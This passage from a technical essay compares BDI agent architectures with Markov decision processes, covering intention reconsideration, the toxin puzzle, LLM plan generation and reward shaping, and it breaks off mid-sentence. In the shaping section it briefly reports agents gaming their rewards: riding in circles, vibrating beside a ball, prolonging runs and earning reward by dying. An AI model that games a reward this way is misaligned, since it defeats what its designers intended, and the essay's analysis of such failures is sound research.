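Simulation samples some of the ways a program can interleave its plans. To check all of them, Archibald, Calder and colleagues turned CAN programs into MDPs in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (2023). Each MDP state consists of the agent's pending events, beliefs and partly executed plans. Each option that CAN leaves open becomes a separate MDP action, such as "handle event 1", "select plan 2" or "advance intention 3". Physical actions have several possible outcomes, whose probabilities the programmer supplies. For the courier in cycle 1, the MDP would include the actions "select P2" and "select P3", and the first would eventually lead to a step with a 20% chance of failing.

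Archibald and colleagues then gave the MDP to model checkers, programs that examine every reachable state. The checkers computed the highest and lowest probabilities of success over all policies, and the policy that attains each.

Their first example is a robot that has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a cheap bag and 10% with an expensive one. The cheap bag is usable only while enough time remains. The best policy uses expensive bags, wraps the more urgent product first, then the other, then moves both. It succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. If the robot has to use at least one cheap bag, the highest probability is 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. With two cheap bags, it is 0. Wrapping and moving failures alone would leave a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the deadlines must rule this out. The lowest probability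 is also 0 whichever bags the robot uses, so a poor order of steps can ruin the mission by itself.

The second example is a rover that must do an experiment at each of two sites and return to base. All its movements succeed, but the lowest probability of completing the mission is again 0. The rover can drive to site 1, switch to its other intention before doing the experiment, drive to site 2, and switch back. Each switch makes a plan fail because the rover is no longer where the plan needs it to be, and CAN discards failed plans, so eventually the rover has no way left to move. The highest probability is 1, but the first policy the model checker found included pointless trips. When Archibald and colleagues asked for the least travel instead, the resulting policy was to finish one site before going to the other.

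This construction keeps the agent's intentions by putting them into the state, a large-scale form of state augmentation. Reward plays only a small part. Archibald and colleagues attach rewards to choices, such as selecting one plan rather than another, because listing all the states an agent might be in is difficult. They express the mission as a condition to reach. They found it hard to combine the two, because their tools treat the expected reward for reaching a condition as infinite whenever the agent might never reach it. The resulting policy is the best way to run a given plan library, so it cannot use a shortcut that appears in none of the plans.

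### Learning and language models inside the cycle

A fixed library is a weakness in situations nobody foresaw, and machine learning is one way to extend it. Agents can also learn in other parts of the cycle. Agiollo and Omicini sort the literature by whether a learned model supports the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. A neural network can handle perception that would be hard to write as symbolic rules. They also include agents whose designers never mention BDI, because a language model's textual description of its surroundings serves as a belief base. They complain that many designers put a powerful model into a generic agent and treat beliefs, goals and intentions as superfluous. This view resembles the strong form of the reward hypothesis, since both hold that a lower-level description makes the higher-level one unnecessary. Agiollo and Omicini object on engineering grounds,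 because they think systems without these concepts are harder to design well.

*astra-langchain4j* (2026) works in the other direction, adding language models to an established BDI toolkit called ASTRA, and reports that such work is still rare.

The least intrusive approach leaves the cycle alone and uses the language model as an interpreter between people and agents. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which lets people write to Jason agents in ordinary language without changing the agents' source code. The system has to find the agent's own term that is closest to the sentence, decide whether the person is telling or asking something, and produce the exact formal content. In tests across ten domains with small models that run on a laptop, it found the right term 82.9% of the time on average and the right kind of message 63.6% of the time. The content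 was exactly right in 25.2% of cases, and both kind and content were right in 17.5%. The best models did much better, with over 90% for the kind of message and 45% for content, and some of the errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks. Still, mistaking the kind of message can have large effects, because the courier acquires a belief when a customer tells it something but a goal when the customer asks it to bring something about.

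Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, go further and have the language model write plans. When an event arrives and no plan applies, their program sends the model the goal, the agent's beliefs and available actions, and plain English descriptions of these. The model may invent subgoals and beliefs but not actions. The program adds the resulting plans to the library and uses them like any other plan. A reply can take many seconds, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan while the agent continues with the others.

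They tested this in 2025 on an agent that had to find its home on a grid, seeing only the neighbouring squares and starting without any plan for the task. Each of four models had five attempts. The agent got home in all five with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrote the most general plans, using variables where other models named particular objects, so a plan can look reusable and still fail. Five attempts on one small task are too few to rank the models, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

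In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026), an agent did not become more accurate by reusing plans it had written in earlier runs. The agent, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, attempted 53 of the easiest questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. It got 9.4% right in a single pass, with or without a library of these plans at the start. When it had several rounds of attempts and a right answer in any round counted, it got 13.2% right, or two more questions. The reused plans made its reasoning better organised, but unreliable web searches and poor tool use held it back more.

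Generated plans also complicate verification. The MDP of Archibald and colleagues includes an action for selecting each plan in the library, so every new plan changes the MDP, and a guarantee computed for the old library may no longer hold.

In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) let a language model change the goals as well. Their agent starts in a simulated delivery environment with a written description of it, a minimal set of commands and no goals. When the agent perceives something it cannot interpret or use, a separate module proposes new goals and writes code to pursue them. The agent then tries the code, keeps what works and discards the rest. It found workable goals, but it became less reliable as the environment grew more complex, and it had trouble carrying successful behaviour forward. Robol and Giorgini give no success rates. A designer who wanted to replace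 such an agent's goals with a reward could not write the whole reward in advance, because some of the goals would not exist yet.

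## Why and when an agent should keep an intention

In the courier's program, the context condition of one failure plan determines how long the robot keeps trying for a load. The programmer needs some way to decide how persistent the robot should be. One argument for persistence is that thinking takes time. Another is that some plans are worthwhile only if the agent carries them through, even when it would rather do something else halfway. These arguments have different consequences for the reward hypothesis.

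### Limited time to think

Bratman thinks intentions should be stable partly because deliberation takes time, and the world may meanwhile change in ways that make the answer useless. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this idea into a design for an agent whose existing plans limit how much it has to think about.

In their design, one component generates ways of carrying out the agent's current plans, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A filter then checks each option against those plans, and the agent normally deliberates only about the compatible ones. A second mechanism, the filter override, checks for signs that an incompatible option is important enough to consider anyway. After an override, the agent deliberates about the incompatible option but may still decide to keep its plan.

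For a courier robot that has settled on North, "load at South" fails the filter. Its designer might let that option through if South's posted payment is at least 5 higher than North's. The robot would then keep its intention if South raised its payment from 10 to 10.1, but would reconsider if South raised it to 20.

These checks save effort only if they take much less work than deliberation, and such quick checks are sometimes wrong. Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot on its way to replace the tube in a broken video display. If Rosie finds that the contrast is turned off, reconsidering saves an expensive tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may spend a long time working out that repair is slightly better, and lose more by the delay than it gains. Ignoring a slightly better spare tube that it finds on arrival is not a defect in Rosie if comparing the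 tubes would have taken more effort than the improvement was worth.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders an intention and bold when it keeps it. A less sensitive override prevents some pointless deliberation but misses more worthwhile changes. No override can avoid both errors. If one triggered deliberation exactly when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option without doing so.

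### The value of deliberating

Suppose that deliberation takes k steps, during which the robot stands still, and that carrying on with its present intention is worth V. The robot should reconsider only if

γᵏ × E[value of the best option after deliberating] > V

where E means the average over what deliberation might reveal.

At the crossroads, the courier's trip to North is worth 9. A message arrives with new terms from South, which the courier would need one step to work out. With probability q, the reward at South is now 20, so going there is worth 18. Otherwise South is no better than North. Deliberating is therefore worth 0.9 × (18q + 9(1 − q)) = 8.1 + 8.1q. The delay loses 0.9 and the expected gain is 8.1q, so deliberating is better than going straight to North only if q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

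If working out the terms takes two steps, q has to be above about 23%. The threshold is also higher once the robot is on its way. When the robot is one step up the north road, carrying on is worth 10 and turning back for a payment of 20 is worth 16.2, so even one step of deliberation is worthwhile only if q is above about 18%.

The calculation gives the robot a reason not to look into every message, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the robot already knows. If the robot knows without further thought that South is worth 9.09 and North 9, the effort of thinking is no reason to go north. Estimating q also takes thought, so an agent that did this calculation carefully every time would use up much of the effort it was trying to save.

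### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers tested these ideas from 1990 to 2004 in a simulated world called Tileworld. The agents and computers of that period were very limited by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid on which a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear while it works. According to *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024), when the robot deliberated, it could rate each hole by dividing the hole's score by the sum of the robot's distance to the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. The filter override compared only scores, and let the robot consider a new hole if the hole's score beat the current one's by more than a set threshold.

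Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a schedule for reconsidering plans. Their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and others reconsidered at intervals in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious ones did better when it changed very fast.

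Pollack later repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer version where the robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one, and the difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world the agent has little to reconsider and plenty of time to do it. In a faster one, thinking is more wasteful, but missing an opportunity also does more harm, because the agent can complete only a small share of the tasks.

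This seems to conflict with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that cautious agents do better in very fast worlds. Planning time may explain part of the difference, judging by experiments in Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). Their agent scored by reaching holes on a 20 × 20 grid, and making a plan took it 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They ran each trial for 15,000 steps and repeated it 25 times. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious one overtook it once the world advanced about 28 steps for each step the agent took. When each plan took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it made a new plan after every move.

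Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, using a theory by Russell and Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action. Its value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the cost of the time it takes. Working this out exactly is impractical, so the agent compares two rough figures. It carries on if

distance to the intended hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes

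where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and there are about four new holes, the right-hand side is 2.5. An agent two steps from its hole then carries on, while one six steps away reconsiders.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, whereas a longer delay makes the courier less willing to reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge say their agent reconsidered sooner because more happens in the world during a long planning period, a possibility the courier's calculation leaves out. They also told their agent in advance how often holes appear and disappear, an advantage that real agents may lack.

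Cariani doubts that these two figures are good estimates of what deliberation is worth. They leave out, among other things, the scores of the holes and how close the new holes are. Cariani also argues that comparing the figures is a simple test of the surroundings and hardly counts as reasoning about reasoning. Cariani instead proposes a rule close to the original filter override, under which an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. For the courier, that respect could be South's posted payment.

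### BDI agents against Markov decision processes

These experiments compared agents only with one another, so they couldn't show how far any agent fell short of the best possible decisions. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure this gap by treating Tileworld as an MDP. Each combination of the agent's position and an arrangement of holes is a separate state, so an n × n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states. That is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and more than 10¹⁶ for 7 × 7.

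The largest grid they solved exactly was 4 × 4. For larger worlds, they had to compare the BDI agent with their own approximate MDP policies. Some accounted for only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another joined four overlapping 4 × 4 solutions into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent.

On a 7 × 7 grid, the policy that tracked three holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent was far ahead when the world changed slowly and never behind when it changed quickly. The BDI agent could see the whole grid, while the agent with the moving window saw only three squares in each direction.

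Simari and Parsons describe the work as preliminary and their approximations as somewhat crude. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning now cope with much larger state spaces, so we shouldn't expect BDI agents to take the lead at the same state-space size today. But the pattern fits the view that intentions are a shortcut worth using only when a better calculation is infeasible.

### A reward that charges for deliberation

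If an agent keeps its intentions only to avoid deliberating, a reward can account for this. The designer adds "deliberate" to the courier's actions and makes it take one time step. Discounting then penalises the delay, as it did in the calculation above, so no further penalty is necessary. If deliberating also drains the battery, the designer can subtract a penalty for that from the reward. *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, by van Zee and Icard, takes a similar approach, modelling Tileworld as an MDP and giving the agent several strategies for deciding when to reason.

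Reinforcement learning also has a counterpart to a short plan, called an option. This is a policy with its own stopping condition, such as "drive towards North until you arrive". Suppose the agent pays a charge c each time it breaks off an option to choose again. It should then break off option o in state s only if

V(s) − c > Q(s, o)

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing and V(s) is the value of the best option available. If c is 0.9, the courier at the crossroads gives up North, worth 9, only when South is worth more than 9.9, which means that South must pay more than 11. So it ignores a raise to 10.1.

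This translation preserves behaviour but requires state augmentation. The robot is penalised for breaking off an option but not for continuing one, so the state has to record which option it is following. The penalty replaces the rule for keeping an intention, but the state still records what the robot intends.

If a trained agent has stored the values of all its options, looking them up takes almost no time, and a charge of 0.9 no longer measures the computation needed to reconsider. The charge then only makes the robot change plans less often, so it misses improvements of up to 0.9 that it could have found with almost no computation. The designer might accept that if other robots plan their routes around this one, but the charge is then justified by coordination rather than by saved computation.

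When deliberation takes a lot of computation, the enlarged MDP doesn't help a robot that must act quickly, because it is harder to solve than the original MDP. It is mainly useful as a standard for judging quick rules such as the filter override.

### When preferences change on the way

Even an agent with unlimited time to think can have a reason to stick to a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even when each choice seems to serve them well.

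To see how, suppose the courier values a reward R that is d steps away at R/(1 + d), instead of using a constant discount factor. Reaching a depot five steps along the main road earns a reward of 10. A lay-by three steps along the same road offers a job with a reward of 6, but taking it leaves no time for the depot. At the start, the lay-by is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the depot 10/6 = 1.67, so the courier plans to drive to the depot. When it reaches the lay-by, the job there is worth 6 and the depot, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so the courier prefers the job. A side road also leads to the depot in five steps and avoids the lay-by, but it has a toll of 0.6 due on arrival.

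| Way of choosing | What the robot does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | sets out for the depot and stops at the lay-by | 6 |
| Sophisticated | foresees that it would stop, and takes the side road | 9.4 |
| Resolute | takes the main road and drives past the lay-by | 10 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, in which an agent adjusts what it does now to the plan it adopted earlier. He argues that resolute agents do better, as this one does by saving 0.6 on the toll. McClennen makes a similar point about social rules in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993). People can often benefit by treating rules as real constraints on their choices, but under the standard theory of rational choice, they can treat a rule only as a maxim, which leaves them with a second-best outcome.

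The obvious objection is that the robot at the lay-by really does prefer the job, and it is hard to see why a ranking it no longer has should count for more than its current one. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare present this as a worry about agency, because such strong resolution makes the agent seem like a machine locked into its plan. The owner of a courier robot might well want such a machine, but then the owner has made the rational choice, by fitting the lock beforehand. This leaves open what the robot should do if it were free to stop.

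This conflict does not arise in an ordinary MDP. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the two extra steps to the depot always reduce its reward of 10 to 8.1 relative to the lay-by's 6, however far away both are. More generally, a policy that is best at the start is still best at every later state it leads to, as long as the model is right and the reward doesn't change. An agent that replans at every step then does as well as one that sticks to its policy. Resolute choice differs from replanning only when the agent's preferences shift, or when its payoff depends on something other than its states and actions.

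### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case of this last kind in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before it is time to drink, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

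The money is harder to get than it looks. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink. When the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink, because by then you will either have the money or not. If you can see this at midnight, it is very hard to form the intention.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the action, rather than an inner command that people can give themselves at will. Those reasons limit what someone can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. Here the million-dollar prize is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but there is no reason to drink it.

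Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it won't drink, fails to form the intention and gets nothing. A resolute chooser that can adopt the plan and keep to it ends up $990,000 better off.

A designer could try to write this offer as an MDP by adding an action called "intend", which sets a flag in the state, and paying $1 million if the flag is set at midnight. The best policy is then to set the flag, take the money and not drink the toxin. But Kavka says an intention is not an inner command of this kind. If the flag instead forced the robot to drink, the best policy would earn $990,000, but the robot would have no choice left to make in the afternoon. The billionaire is paying for a policy, meaning what the agent would freely do later, whereas rewards in an MDP depend only on states and actions.

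### Whether an intention can be a reason for itself

A resolute chooser might say that it drinks the toxin because it decided to. The "bootstrapping" objection to this is that if deciding to do something gave people a new reason to do it, they could make any foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it.

Rewarding the courier for keeping its intention could make it stick to a mistake. Suppose it misreads its map and settles on a third depot, East, which also gives a reward of 10 but is four steps away. Going to East is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while going to North is worth 9. Now suppose the designer represents the intention as a bonus of 3 for arriving at the intended depot. East is then worth 0.9³ × 13, or about 9.48, which is more than North, so the robot keeps driving to East even after it notices the mistake.

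Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, addresses the closely related puzzle of how forming an intention can make it subjectively rational to follow through, even if you would abandon the plan if you reconsidered it. Hinchman proposes that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" later by the story they tell about what they are doing.

Bratman replies that an intention affects which questions the agent asks and which options it considers, but is not an extra reason for the option it chose. Whether it is rational not to reconsider depends on the agent's general habits of reconsidering, which are reasonable if they have good consequences overall. So a courier that drives to East without rechecking the map may be acting reasonably if rechecking usually wastes more time than it saves. But once it has checked and seen that North is nearer, its earlier decision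 is no reason to keep driving to East.

Bratman restricts this argument from good habits for reflective agents like us, because a person who followed a good rule while seeing that it gave a worse result this time would be engaging in "rule-worship". But he conjectures that an unrestricted version may be more appropriate for designing artificial agents with limited resources.

Bratman adds a no-regret condition to deal with temptation, because the robot at the lay-by may have reconsidered and still prefer the job. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the condition. It supports sticking to a plan if, once the plan is over, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret having given it up. The courier meets this condition because at the end of the trip 10 is better than 6. The toxin drinker does not, because they would have had the money without drinking. On this view it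 is rational to drive past the lay-by and irrational to drink the toxin, so an agent that reasons this way forgoes the million.

A reward can reproduce the first of these verdicts fairly easily. If the designer rewards the robot courier according to how it would rank the outcomes at the end of the trip, the robot will drive past the lay-by even if it replans at every step. It needs no resolve, because the reward has removed the temptation. The reward therefore preserves the behaviour but does not model an agent that resists temptation.

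Full resolution is harder to translate into reward. To make a replanning agent drink the toxin, the designer would have to record the adopted plan in the state and penalize the agent by more than $10,000 for dropping it. A large enough penalty of this kind would also keep the courier on the road to East after it found its mistake.

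## Translating intentions into policies and back

Designers have to set the penalty for dropping a plan separately in each case. Some researchers have instead looked for general methods that would turn any set of intentions into a policy, or any policy into a set of intentions.

### From decision trees to possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff's logic has no probabilities or payoffs, but its worlds can come from a model that has both. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) starts from a decision tree. The agent picks the branch at decision nodes, events outside the agent's control determine the branch at chance nodes, and end nodes have payoffs. In their example, a politician, Phil, can keep a safe seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200 to him, or run for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can also commission an opinion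 poll before he decides.

The conversion removes the chance nodes one at a time. For each possible outcome, it makes a copy of the tree in which that outcome is certain. Each copy has to be consistent, so if Phil would win the Senate seat in one, he wins it there whether or not he polls first. A copy's probability is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes fixed in it. Phil's tree becomes four copies, because he would either win or lose and the poll would either show approval of the switch or not.

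Each copy now branches only where Phil has a choice, so it is the kind of tree used in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The probabilities belong to the belief-accessible worlds, and the payoffs belong to paths through the goal-accessible worlds. The agent gets the intention-accessible worlds by applying a decision rule to the original tree and keeping only the paths the rule selects.

Different decision rules produce different kinds of intention. If Phil uses maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best, he intends to run for the House whatever the result of a poll. If he maximises expected value, he intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate if a majority approves and for the House if not. This intention is conditional because the value of a poll depends on how Phil would respond to each result.

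Rao and Georgeff prove that whichever plan the rule picks, the agent in the resulting model intends that there be a path on which it carries out that plan. But the conversion covers only one decision at one time, and Rao and Georgeff (1995) acknowledge in *BDI Agents* that it does not deal with commitment to earlier decisions. Suppose South raises its payment from 10 to 10.1 after the courier has settled on North. If the courier converts a new tree with the higher payment, its new intention worlds contain only the trip to South.

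### Two descriptions of the same agent

In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) look for a translation in both directions. They describe an MDP agent by the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Π⟩ and a BDI agent by ⟨S, A, T, B, D, I, Del, M⟩. The components correspond as follows:

| Role | MDP agent | BDI agent |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and transitions | S, A, T | S, A, T |
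| Which state the agent is in | probability distribution P | beliefs B |
| What the agent is after | reward R | desires D |
| What it will do | policies Π | intentions I |
| How it decides | solves the MDP | deliberation Del picks an intention, and means-ends reasoning M finds a plan |

Simari and Parsons then leave rewards and desires aside, reasoning that rewards only serve to determine policies and desires are only a step towards intentions. This simplifies the problem, but the translation then connects what the two agents do and not why they do it.

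An intention here is a state that the agent has committed itself to bringing about. An i-plan, short for intention-plan, is a fixed sequence of actions for getting there from a given state. Suppose an i-plan consists of the actions ψ₁, …, ψₚ and the agent expects it to lead through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₚ. The plan *obeys* a policy π if

π(sᵢ₋₁) = ψᵢ for every i from 1 to p

In words, the policy recommends the plan's next action in every state the agent expects to pass through. A policy *conforms to* a plan if the same equation holds for the states that the actions actually produce. A policy can satisfy one relation but not the other when an action has an unexpected result, such as when the agent discovers a fallen tree.

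### Plans that obey a policy

Proposition 1 applies when the agent always knows the state and every action has exactly one outcome. In that case, if deliberation always selects the intention with the highest reward and means-ends reasoning always selects the plan with the highest reward, every i-plan obeys the optimal policy. The intention-based agent and the policy-based agent both look for the best path through the same states, so they find the same one.

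The BDI and MDP couriers must break ties in the same way, as Simari and Parsons point out. Otherwise the BDI courier may go to North and the MDP courier to South, for the same return of 9. They must also discount in the same way. Simari and Parsons suggest dividing the reward for a plan's i-th action by i, as one of many possible valuations. If an agent must choose between a reward of 6 on the first step and a reward of 10 on the second, this method values them at 6 and 5, while a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 6 and 9. An agent that divided by i would therefore choose the first reward, against a policy based on the discount factor.

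Proposition 2 extends the claim to actions with several possible outcomes. Deliberation and means-ends reasoning now have to maximise expected utility, and the conclusion is again that every i-plan obeys the optimal policy. According to the proof, the earlier argument still applies.

It doesn't, at least for plans that are fixed sequences. Suppose the courier can take a small load worth 0.7 on the spot, or drive to a warehouse for a load worth 1. The warehouse load is equally likely to be in the left bay or the right bay. The robot will see which when it arrives, but has time to enter only one of them. Without discounting, the options are worth:

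| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drive to the warehouse, then enter the bay with the load | 1 |
| Take the small load | 0.7 |
| Drive to the warehouse, then enter the left bay | 0.5 |
| Drive to the warehouse, then enter the right bay | 0.5 |

The best policy is to drive to the warehouse. A fixed sequence of actions must specify the bay in advance, so the best fixed sequence is to take the small load, which departs from the best policy at the first step. A robot that values plans as fixed sequences rates the drive at 0.5 and never sets out, so being willing to replan on arrival does not help it. If it took its later replanning into account, it would no longer be valuing a fixed sequence.

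The proposition holds here if plans can be conditional. The plan "Drive to the warehouse, then enter whichever bay has the load" is worth 1 and agrees with the policy throughout. It has the same form as Phil's intention to poll first and then choose. AgentSpeak programs can also branch, through the context conditions of their plans, so the problem lies in the definition of an i-plan and not in BDI agents generally.

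Proposition 3 concerns agents that may not know which state they are in. It relies on Proposition 2, treating each probability distribution over the states as a state. The warehouse is also a counterexample to Proposition 3, since full knowledge of the state is a special case.

Simari and Parsons also give an algorithm, policyToIplan, that extracts a plan from any policy. It follows the policy from the current state, assuming each action has its most likely outcome, until it reaches a state of locally highest value. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the i-plan. At the warehouse the two outcomes are equally likely, so suppose the algorithm picks the left bay. It returns "drive, then enter the left bay", which obeys the optimal policy along the assumed path but is worth only 0.5. The small load would have been the better plan, so a plan that obeys the optimal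 policy is not necessarily the best one.

### Policies that conform to a plan

The reverse translation could be more useful in practice. An MDP may be too large to solve, as the bigger Tileworlds were, while a person who knows the domain can still write a sensible plan. Simari and Parsons's algorithm iplanToPolicy turns such plans into numbers. For a single plan ψ with utility U(ψ), the i-th action on the path gets

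val(sᵢ₋₁, ψᵢ) = i · U(ψ)

and every state-action pair off the path gets 0. When there are several plans, the algorithm puts them in order and keeps counting from one plan to the next. It then uses these numbers as rewards and runs value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the rewards and the values of its neighbours. This also fills in values for states off the path, so that a robot that strays can find its way back. The procedure can stop early and still return something usable. Proposition 4 asserts that the resulting policy conforms to the given plans.

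To test this, take the courier's plan to drive two steps north, with a utility of 1. The first step pays 1 and the second pays 2. At the depot the run ends, and nothing more is paid. The robot can also turn back from the halfway point to the crossroads, which pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing from the halfway point is worth 2. Turning back and repeating the first step forever is worth V, where

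V = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × V, so V = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.74

The best policy is therefore to shuttle between the crossroads and the halfway point and never load. In their illustration, Simari and Parsons also give the goal state a value of 3. If the courier received that once, a step after its last action on the road, finishing would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, still slightly too little to make it the better choice. A reward of 3 at every later step would be enough.

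The proof relies on the rewards increasing along the path. That would be enough for an agent that simply picked the action with the largest reward in its current state, because only the plan's action has a reward above 0. Value iteration instead adds up all the rewards the agent can collect later, so it treats a reward meant to mark the path as one the agent can collect repeatedly.

Proposition 4 also fails when two plans need different actions in the same state. For example, one of the courier's plans may start at the crossroads by going north for a load, while another starts there by going south to recharge. A deterministic policy over places can follow only one of them, whatever the rewards are.

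### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into loops like this long ago, because they often add extra rewards to speed up learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an earlier bicycle-riding program that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever reaching it. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. The problem persists now that language models write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task.

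Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures to the form of the added reward. Their remedy starts from a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and has to pay the gain back when it returns. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, as the proof in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows, and leave only

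γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of every final state is 0, the first term disappears. It also approaches 0 in a run that never ends, if the potential is bounded. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and cannot affect how the policies rank.

For the courier, let the potential be 1 at the crossroads, 2 at the halfway point and 0 at North, and let arriving at North earn a real reward of 10.

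| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Crossroads to halfway point | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Halfway point back to crossroads | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Halfway point to North | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

From the halfway point, finishing is now worth 10 − 2 = 8. Shuttling back and forth forever is worth −2, even though one of its two moves earns a positive reward. Without the extra reward, the values would be 10 and 0, so the difference is 10 either way.

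Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from the usual rescaling of the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the MDP. The potential must also be zero at the end of a finite run, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If North kept a potential of 3 while South had 0, a direct trip to North would gain an extra 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, and the robot would no longer be indifferent between the depots.

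Potential-based shaping prevents loops because it cannot change what is optimal, which also makes it unsuitable for representing an intention. If the real reward is 10 at either depot, South remains as good as North even when the potentials rise towards North. Without any real reward, finishing and shuttling are both worth −2 from the halfway point. An intention to load at North is supposed to break such ties, but a proper potential cannot break them.

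A plan can still act as a hint. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its initial estimates of how good each action is. A plan can supply those estimates and help the robot find North sooner. It can also mark a sequence of subgoals, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states.

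Hints can also mislead. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* considers a grid with a goal and patches of lava, both of which end the run. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Halfway there, the best step forward earns an extra reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential resets to 0 at death as well as at the goal. The extra rewards over a whole run add up to the same total whether it ends in the lava or at the goal, so the best policy is unaffected, but a learner that has not yet found the goal gets a large reward for dying.

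### Policies over internal states

Simari and Parsons point out that even a correct policy for the courier's current plan is only a "snapshot" of the BDI agent, and may no longer be valid once the agent switches to another intention.

Their solution is to work out which intention the agent would adopt in each possible state, plan from there, and make the first action of that plan the policy's action for that state. This requires no rewards. They concede that it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP, and present it as only of theoretical interest.

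It also assumes that the state of the world determines the intention. That is true of an agent that deliberates afresh in every state, but not of one that sticks to its decisions. Two identical couriers could be at the crossroads when South is paying 10.1 and still go different ways. One settled on North before the raise and ignores it, while the other had not yet chosen and goes south. The world is in the same state for both, so no deterministic policy over world states can describe both.

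The general repair is a policy over pairs (s, m), where s is the state of the world and m is the agent's internal state. It needs two rules. An action rule π(s, m) selects what to do, and an update rule u(m, s′) gives the next internal state once the world has moved to s′. The transition probabilities for the pairs are

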